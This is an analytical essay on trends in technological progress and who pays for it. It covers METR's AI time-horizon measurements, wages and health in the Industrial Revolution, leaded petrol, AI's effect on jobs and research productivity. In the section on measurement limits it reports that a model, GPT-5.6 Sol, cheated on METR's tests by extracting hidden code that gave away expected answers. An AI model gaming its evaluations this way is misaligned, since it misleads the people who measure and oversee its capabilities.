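Researchers have been arguing about when established trends in AI will break. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit organisation, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR pays specialists to do tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task about six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs for the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

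The fitted chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, a model would complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually spends much less time on them.

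In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. METR rejected an S-shaped fit because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off below about five hours.

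Ge and colleagues' curve had a smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. But they chose it to minimise errors in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the few latest models. METR minimised errors in the logarithm, so a 10 percent miss counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair. They also tested both curves only on the data used to fit them, and described their work as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

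They supported the S-curve with a second model, based on a theory of what causes progress. In this model, a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning, which began to drive progress in late 2024. When one technology slows as the next speeds up, their product can look exponential until the last one levels off. The model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, then began to flatten. It predicted that progress would level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

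### What happened in 2026

The newest measurements are far above both projections in the table, which are an extension of METR's seven-month doubling from GPT-5 and the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. The last measured figure, a working week, comes from METR's November 2026 update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Date | Doubling every seven months | Simple S-curve | Measured horizon |
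|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3 hours | under 5 hours | about 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 4 hours | under 5 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 10 hours | under 5 hours | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

The simple S-curve failed almost at once. The second model of Ge and colleagues allowed more growth, but a plateau starting in July 2026 would have been at perhaps seven hours, also much too low. They could attribute the continued progress to a new breakthrough, which their theory allows, but unless they specify beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, the theory can accommodate any result. No measurement so far can exclude an S-curve with a much higher ceiling.

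The AI time horizon has kept growing, but faster than the 2025 exponential trend implied. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that extending the old trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gave a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January she had guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, and by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months. In the terms used for aircraft and superconductors, this break was an upward change of rate.

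### How far the test can measure

These numbers become less certain as the tasks get longer. METR warned in May 2026 that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it nearly included the S-curve's ceiling.

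Models can also cheat by exploiting bugs in the tests. In June METR (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doing this, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

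Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks. This makes a reading of 40 hours more credible than it would have been in the spring, but it also means the latest figure and the earlier ones come from different sets of tasks.

The human times are a further source of error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timing of people at work for 29 percent of the 228 earlier tasks and used an expert's figure instead. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for such uncertainties. A plausible systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent.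 Such an error shifts the horizons of early and late models together, so it cannot explain why the horizon grew about seventeenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, when the S-curve had room for little more than a doubling. METR may also have had stronger people do the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, but this remains untested.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon do not always require equal improvements in ability, even if the horizon is measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily below and above that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparently steady progress on METR's chart while models' horizons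 were between 2 and 30 minutes may have required little improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

The trend also applies mainly to tasks that a computer can mark, but the November update included some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to score, none of which was useful. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with the AI companies' own records of research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. The doubling time is good evidence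 of technical improvement on well-specified software tasks, but it does not measure how much of its research a company could hand over to AI, for which companies have only a few months of data.

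## Who paid for the gains that averages report?

Suppose ten people each earn $100 a week until one of them buys a machine that does most of the work six of the others did by hand.

| | Weekly income before | Weekly income after |
|---|---|---|
| Six hand workers | $100 each | $80 each |
| Three shopkeepers | $100 each | $110 each |
| The machine's owner | $100 | $390 |

The ten people's total income rises from $1,000 to $1,200. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of people, therefore rises by 20 percent, although six of the ten are now 20 percent poorer. World income per person is also a mean. The median, which is the middle income when everyone is ranked from poorest to richest, falls from $100 to $80.

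The median shows the loss here but can miss others. If the machine had hurt only four people, the median would not have fallen. Neither the mean nor the median tracks individuals, so both would stay the same if a well-paid weaver and a poor mill hand swapped incomes.

The six hand workers lose $120 a week between them, and the other four people gain $320. The winners could repay every loss and still be $200 ahead. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Much cost-benefit analysis still uses this test, which shows whether the gains are large enough to cover the losses but not whether the losers are compensated. If the winners do pay, everyone has at least as much money as before. If they don't, calling the machine a net benefit requires a judgment, which income statistics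 can't settle, that the winners' gains outweigh six losses of $20.

### Output and wages in industrial Britain

Economists have argued for well over a century about whether something similar happened in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared output per worker with real wages, which are adjusted for the prices of what workers buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen estimated that the return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.

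Later work has narrowed the gap between output and wages. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated Allen's calculation of output per worker and got 39 percent. Newer estimates of national output give almost the same figure. The rise in wages is much less certain, as the four series Crafts compares show.

| Wage series | Rise in average real wages, 1780–1840 |
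|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Wages grew less than a third as much as output per worker on Feinstein's series, but more than output per worker on Clark's, so on Clark's figures the average worker did not fall behind. Allen traces Clark's higher figure mainly to a different index of consumer prices. When he combined what he considered the best parts of the two indexes, the result was much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that wages also pause on Clark's series, though the shift away from labour is smaller.

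Crafts also points out that there are two ways to adjust wages for prices. Workers care about what their pay will buy, which in 1800 was mostly food and housing. Employers compare pay with the price of what their workers make, and cotton cloth and other British manufactures were becoming much cheaper. Pay could therefore rise much more relative to the price of cloth than to the price of bread. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 percent, while pay rose by 27 percent relative to the prices of what workers bought and by 40 percent relative to the prices of what Britain produced.

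The second measure is the right one for working out how employers and workers divided the income from production. Using it, Crafts finds that workers' share of national income was about 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44 percent. Profits took a larger share, but mostly at the expense of landowners' rents. Part of the gain from cheap cloth also went to foreigners, who bought much of the cloth.

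Crafts therefore thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Steam engines, for example, added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. If this is right, the period is a poor example of machines enriching owners at the expense of workers in general, though many individual workers still ended up much worse off.

### The handloom weavers

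Spinning machines had at first made the handloom weavers prosperous. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300, and the supply of cheap yarn raised demand for weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe the 1780s and 1790s as a golden age for weavers, who worked at home and reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn, and many spinners who had lost their work to machines took it up.

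A weaver's average weekly pay then fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average of the four amounts was 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. By the 1830s weavers reportedly worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Cotton was the most inventive industry in the country, yet average pay across the industry, including the mills, fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820.

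The power loom, which wove by machine in factories, can't fully explain the early fall in weavers' pay, though Acemoglu and Johnson put most of the blame on it. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, up from 184,000 weavers in 1806. Most of the drop in pay therefore came while people still wove most cotton cloth by hand, and newcomers to the trade probably helped push rates down. The number of power looms then rose quickly, to at least 100,000 by 1833, and only 43,000 handloom weavers were left by 1850.

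Weavers had difficulty moving to other work. The cotton mills did not expand fast enough to absorb many of them until the 1820s, and mill owners preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. The historian E. P. Thompson also stressed that weavers who entered a mill gave up working at home with their families, where they could talk and sing at the loom and choose when to eat.

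The weavers petitioned Parliament repeatedly, but it never compensated them. Making up the difference between their pay in 1806 and in 1820 would have cost about £7 million a year, or roughly 2.5 percent of national income. Such a subsidy would have attracted still more people to the trade, so paying weavers to retrain or move would have made more sense. In 1833, Parliament did vote £20 million to compensate slave owners in the colonies for their economic loss.

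British wage series also leave out the people who grew the cotton. The American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and enslaved people did most of the work. Accounts of British productivity reflect their labour only in the low price of raw cotton.

### Height and health

The mill towns were also unhealthy. In parts of Manchester, 33 privies served 7,095 people, or one for every 215 people. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* reports that national life expectancy improved between 1750 and 1820, then stagnated until 1870. According to *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, survival in towns improved greatly before about 1830, then worsened until the 1860s, especially for young children.

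A national average can stagnate even when no place becomes less healthy. Suppose life expectancy is 42 in the countryside and 32 in towns. If the share of people living in towns rises from 20 to 50 percent, the national average falls from 40 to 37, even though life expectancy hasn't changed in either place. Improvements in the towns would have to make up for this shift before the average could rise.

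Industry did not cause all the extra deaths. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* notes that deaths in early childhood rose at about the same time in rural and urban areas across Europe and North America, and suggests that scarlet fever had become deadlier. But Liverpool and Manchester lost many more infants and young children than other equally crowded districts. Their large populations of destitute Irish migrants may explain part of the difference.

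Historians also study height, because children who eat badly or are often ill grow less. Military records suggest that people became shorter during parts of the early industrial period in both Britain and the United States. The main reason for doubt, given in the World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015), is that most armies relied on volunteers. In a boom, the men who enlist are probably those with the worst prospects elsewhere. Poorer men tend to be shorter, so the average height of recruits could fall even if the population's did not.

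In reply, *Shrinking in a growing economy is not so puzzling after all* (2018) argues that selection could explain the decline in heights only if men and women in scores of independent samples had all selected themselves in the same direction, an "unfathomable coincidence". But this would be less of a coincidence if economic growth gave taller, healthier people better options everywhere. Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, linked American military records to the census to correct for who enlisted, and still found a decline of 0.64 inches among people born between 1832 and 1860. The American decline is therefore probably real. The British one is less certain, because the records of British soldiers show strong signs of the same selection.

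### Did workers have to wait?

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles probably persuaded him, and they use the episode to argue that higher productivity does not by itself raise wages.

Their argument depends on the difference between what workers produce on average and what one more worker would add. A nearly automatic mill with two attendants produces a huge amount per worker, but if a third would add nothing, the owner has no reason to offer higher pay to attract one. Automation can still help workers if cheaper products make related industries expand, as weaving did after spinning was mechanized. It helps them more reliably when it comes with new tasks for people. After about 1850, railways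 and modern factories needed many more people for design, repair and clerical work.

Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and until 1824 the law banned workers from joining together to seek higher pay. Employers, meanwhile, could agree not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. Acemoglu and Johnson also see the direction of invention as a choice. Inventors could have concentrated on machines that made workers more useful, and owners could have run factories with shorter hours and better conditions.

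However, workers' growing political power does not easily explain why wages began to rise. Historians broadly agree that real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had little legal protection until 1871. Greater power may have helped to keep wages rising later.

Allen attributes the eventual rise in wages to the accumulation of capital. In his model, new machines raised the return on capital and shifted income to its owners, who saved much of it. By the middle of the nineteenth century, their savings had paid for enough mills, railways and houses that further gains in productivity raised wages too. The pause in wage growth also disappears from the model if the population doesn't grow. But capital, new kinds of job and political reform all increased over the same few decades, so a model that fits the data cannot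 show which mattered most.

Allen's explanation implies that wages should catch up in a new wave of automation once investment does, while Acemoglu and Johnson's implies that they may never catch up unless new tasks appear and workers have the power to bargain.

Optimists can reply that later generations gained, with real wages more than doubling between 1840 and 1900. Slower innovation would also have hurt people. Britain's population grew about three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had earlier in the eighteenth century. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820, because each extra worker would have had less land and capital to work with. In the wage series he uses, real wages rose by about 12 percent.

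This is a strong argument against stopping the machines, but it doesn't show that the weavers had to bear so much of the loss. A weaver who was 40 in 1820 would have been 70 in 1850, about when the gains became widespread. The people who gained most had not yet been born, so they could not have paid him back.

### Leaded petrol

Handloom weavers at least had a connection with the industry that harmed them, but an external cost falls on people who neither chose the activity nor were paid for it. Leaded petrol imposed such a cost on almost everyone who lived near a road.

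In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. This let engines compress the fuel more and get more power from it. Sales began in 1923. The harm from leaded petrol was foreseeable, because people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned in 1922 that the additive could be a serious menace to public health. In October 1924 five workers who made it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and more than thirty others fell ill. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

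The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee examined about 250 men over several months, mainly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that slower damage might still appear with longer use and asked for research to continue. The industry paid for most of that research for the next four decades.

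The committee had studied grown men, but young children were in more danger. They absorb more of the lead they swallow, they play in dusty places, and their brains are still developing. Children near heavy traffic were exposed to the most lead, and in American cities many of them were poor or Black. Average blood lead in the United States fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980 as refiners cut the amount of lead in petrol. This decline is good evidence that petrol was a major source, although old paint and water pipes also contained lead.

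The sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol, or about 2.6 each. People born in the late 1960s had lost nearly six points on average. In 2011 Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield put the worldwide benefits of removing lead from petrol at about $2.4 trillion and 1.2 million fewer early deaths a year. They had to extrapolate from the countries with the best data, so their figures are rough. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, almost a century after Clark's warning, but many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

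GDP included sales of leaded petrol but not the harm it did to children, because GDP values most things at the prices people pay for them. Lost IQ points had no price, so statisticians subtracted nothing for them, and if parents paid a doctor to treat lead poisoning, that added to GDP. The damage did reduce output decades later, because people with lower IQs tend to earn less, but this appears in the accounts only as a slightly smaller total, with nothing to identify lead as the cause. Statisticians deduct wear on machines when they calculate net output, but not harm to people's brains.

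Drivers benefited from better engines, but they could have had much of that benefit without the lead, because blending alcohol into petrol also prevents knocking, as Midgley knew. A fair test of net benefit would compare leaded petrol with the best alternative available, and leaded petrol looks much worse in that comparison than it does when the alternative is weaker engines.

### Costs to animals

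Even perfect accounts of human welfare would leave out farm animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, roughly ten times the human population. Most of them are chickens, and industrial farms raise most of those.

Breeding has made farmed chickens grow much faster. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised chicken strains from 1957 and 2005 on the same feed and weighed them at eight weeks. The older strain averaged 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Such gains have made meat affordable for many more people. But the birds' legs often can't support such rapid growth. A study of 51,000 British chickens, published in 2008, found that more than a quarter walked badly at about 40 days old, and about 3 percent could hardly walk.

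Figures for human income, schooling and life expectancy don't measure how much chickens suffer. Whether this suffering outweighs the benefits of cheap meat depends on how much chickens can feel and how much their feelings matter, and people disagree about both. But there are so many chickens that giving each one even a small weight could change the overall result. Innovation has also spared millions of horses from heavy work by replacing them with tractors and lorries.

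### AI and employment

Economists are now looking for signs that artificial intelligence is putting people out of work. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations where AI could do most of the work. Employment in this group fell by 13 percent from late 2022 relative to less affected occupations, even after the researchers accounted for how individual firms were doing. A few weeks later, researchers at Yale University and the Brookings Institution found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true, because young people in those occupations are a small part of the workforce. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess* adds that tariffs and a growing number of graduates could also explain why graduates were struggling to find work.

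The signs were stronger by 2026. In September, Palmer (2026) reported in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that some graduates, especially in computer science, faced a job market as tough as in a major recession.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded RAISE US with more than $500 million to help workers change careers. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

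*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown attribute the missing jobs to employers failing to hire workers rather than laying them off.

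When AI reduces hiring, the people who lose out are hard to identify. A handloom weaver knew what he used to earn, but a graduate rarely learns that a firm would have hired one more person without AI. A government that wanted to compensate such people would not know whom to pay. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to put full employment first, using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education.

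*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy McKinsey, projects that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but estimates that about 11 million people (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations. More than 70 percent of the declining jobs are in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the workforce, while most of the growing ones are in the best-paid two-fifths. Only about one worker in seven could make the move with little or no retraining. If these projections are right, average pay could rise while many low-paid workers lose their jobs and can't easily get the new ones.

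The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The decline they measure starts only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms had reorganised their work around AI, so these other causes probably explain more of the early decline than of the later decline.

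The researchers also found that in industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the wider economy, that share had hardly changed. This suggests that AI is playing some part, but the same industries may have hired unusually many beginners during the boom. The published figures do not separate these causes, so AI could account for most of the 1.5 million missing jobs or only a small fraction.

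## What has kept progress going, and can those causes be relied on?

Charts of past growth can't by themselves show that technology will keep producing gains, though even people who object to how the gains were shared usually assume it will. For example, two villages could each have increased their harvests by 2 percent a year for fifty years, one by breeding better grain and the other by clearing forest. Their charts would look identical, but if the second village has only one small wood left, its growth is about to stop. Only someone who knows how the villagers raised their harvests could tell which village that is.

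A forecaster who knows the cause of a trend can also check that cause each year, besides the trend itself. Research is an obvious cause of technical progress, and economists have measured how much research each further improvement takes.

### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

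growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is spending on research divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A firm that spends $10 million on research when such a worker earns $100,000 counts as having 100 researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. Research productivity is the rate of improvement per researcher. If a technology improves by 10 percent a year with 1,000 researchers, and later needs 2,000 to improve at the same rate, research productivity has halved.

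The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Someone looking only at transistor counts would have missed this rising effort.

The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the paper's calculations more cautiously. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able. Graduate wages would then understate what a good researcher costs, and the method would count too many researchers. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues assumed that researchers' wages had risen one percentage point a year faster than graduates' wages. The table shows the results.

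| What improved | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −4.1% |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8% |
| US farming as a whole | 1970–2007 | −2.7% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% or −5.2% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% or +2.3% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −2.5% |

For chips, the adjustment reduces the total decline from 18-fold to about 12-fold. Each crop has two figures, one counting only research into seeds and the other also counting research into pests and weeds. Bloom and colleagues write that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", but cotton is an exception when pest and weed research is included.

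"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that drug companies' research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014 while their research productivity fell by a factor of five, so drug approvals less than doubled. Productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 and then partly recovered. The paper warns that counting approvals gives a trivial drug the same weight as a great one.

For the whole economy, the measure of progress is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, recounts in *Draft for comment* how the economist Robert Solow first calculated it in the 1950s. American output per worker more than doubled between 1909 and 1949, while capital per worker grew by only about 30 percent. Solow attributed seven-eighths of the gain to better techniques, broadly defined.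 By Bloom and colleagues' measure, total factor productivity growth fell by almost half between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold.

### Jones's growth equation

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this could not be right. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, and growth had not increased fivefold. Jones generalised the equation to

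growth rate of *A* = *δSA*^(−*β*)

where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant. Romer's model is the special case in which *β* is zero. If *β* is positive, each advance makes the next one harder. This could happen because scientists have to study longer to reach the frontier of their subject. In medicine, a new drug also has to beat the good drugs that doctors already prescribe.

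For *A* to grow at a constant rate, *S* has to grow *β* times as fast as *A*. According to the appendix, *β* is about 2.5 for the American economy, so technology can improve by 2 percent a year only if the number of researchers rises by 5 percent a year. The next table shows how growth would change from 2 percent if the number of researchers rose more slowly.

| Number of researchers | Growth rate now | After 50 years | After 100 years |
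|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 5% a year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Rises 1% a year | 2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Stays the same | 2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In the first row, a country that starts with 1,000 researchers needs roughly 12,000 after 50 years and more than 130,000 after a century. In the last row, progress slows but never stops, and after a century technology is about twice as good as at the start. Crawford therefore argues that ideas can get harder to find without causing stagnation.

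The actual number of researchers has grown quickly, but probably not quickly enough to sustain 2 percent growth. According to the appendix, it rose 1.9-fold in the rich countries plus China and Russia between 1994 and 2015, or about 3 percent a year. With a *β* of 2.5, that would eventually support growth of 1.2 percent. Part of the increase came from a larger share of people going into research, and that share can't rise forever.

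### Are ideas the problem?

One of several criticisms of these measurements concerns how they define an idea. Bloom and colleagues treat a constant percentage gain as a constant flow of ideas, but a doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and a doubling today adds tens of billions. They concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. This matters little to a forecaster who extends a trend of constant percentage growth, because sustaining that growth has required more researchers.

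Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the method compares this year's growth with this year's researchers. Farm research can take decades to have its full effect, and the standard models assume its benefits end 35 or 50 years after the spending. This is a real flaw, but a delay alone can't explain much of the decline in research productivity. If the number of researchers grows by 5 percent a year and their work takes 20 years to affect growth, the method divides growth by about 2.7 times as many researchers as it should. This makes research productivity look too low by the same proportion every year, so it doesn't create a decline.

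Their other objection is stronger. Knowledge can become obsolete, for example when insects evolve resistance to a pesticide, so some research only replaces what has been lost. If a tenth of useful knowledge becomes obsolete each year and researchers add 100 units a year, the stock settles at 1,000 units, where the 100 new units replace the 100 that expire. Growth stops even though researchers are as productive as ever. Alston and Pardey conclude that slower growth per researcher doesn't prove that ideas are harder to find.

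Alston and Pardey accept that growth per unit of research effort has fallen, and their data show a 38-fold decline between 1935 and 2005. Their model and Jones's equation support much the same forecast, since both require research to keep expanding if technology is to keep improving. If research stopped, Jones's equation implies that technology would stay at its current level, while Alston and Pardey's model implies that productivity would eventually fall.

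The most recent challenge is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). It uses American census and patent records from 1977 to 2021 to separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined. The first turns research into ideas, measured by patents, and the second turns ideas into growth.

One study found that patents per dollar of research had risen across all firms. Earlier studies had found a decline partly because their samples were dominated by manufacturers, whose share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, or by publicly traded firms. A firm that doubled its research spending typically got about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 percent more in the 2010s.

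The link between a firm's patents and its growth has held steady or strengthened, but it should have weakened if firms were now patenting weaker ideas. The decline was in the growth that patents don't explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas, and they list regulation and market structure among the other things that can affect growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly argues that ideas may have become harder to sell.

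Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and their data start in 1977, so their data can't explain the decline since the 1930s. But if they are right about recent decades, removing whatever stops good ideas from spreading may do more for growth than hiring more researchers.

### Gordon against Mokyr

Two professors at Northwestern University made this a public debate in the 2010s. The economist Robert Gordon argued that electricity, running water and the combustion engine had transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once, as when motor vehicles replaced horses in cities. He added that an ageing population, stalled gains in education and rising debt would hold growth back. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he forecast that output per hour would rise by 1.2 percent a year between 2015 and 2040.

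The economic historian Joel Mokyr replied in an essay for VoxEU that "the best is still to come". Scientists depend on instruments, he argued, and instruments were improving fast. Better microscope lenses in the 1820s led to the germ theory of disease, and X-ray crystallography, developed in 1912, helped reveal the structure of DNA forty years later. Researchers could also search the world's knowledge almost for free. Mokyr added that demand for invention never runs out because each solution creates a new problem, as antibiotics did when bacteria became resistant to them.

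Mokyr opened the essay by calling history "always a bad guide to the future", which fits his choice to argue from causes rather than a trend. But Bloom and colleagues' results pose a problem for his argument. Instruments and databases improved throughout the period they studied, yet each doubling of chip density still took more researchers than the last. Better tools had helped, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty. Mokyr's case therefore depends on the next generation of tools helping more than earlier ones did. The argument from demand is also incomplete, since needing a new antibiotic doesn't make one easier to find.

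Productivity data since then fit Gordon's view at first and Mokyr's later. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, half the rate of the internet boom around 2000. From the end of 2019 to 2025 it grew by roughly 2 percent a year, well above Gordon's forecast and close to the average since the Second World War. Much of Europe did worse. Six years of data are too few to settle a 25-year forecast, especially because a pandemic during those years temporarily closed many low-productivity businesses.

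### AI as a new supply of research effort

In Jones's equation, *S* does not have to be human. If AI systems can do research, the supply of effort no longer depends on how many people are born and trained, and the link between output and ideas that ended when families became smaller could return.

In autumn 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the proof has a version for the proof-checking program Lean, and that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said it used a completely new construction. Aaronson describes two more results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*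 (November 2026). Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, also with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s that is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a long-sought method for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, in time proportional to the size of the problem and without making random choices. They wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas and that they had checked, simplified and clarified them.

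These results show that AI can find ideas that good researchers had missed, not just save them time. But people had already chosen the problems, and a computer can check many proofs without a laboratory, whereas most technologies also have to work in the physical world.

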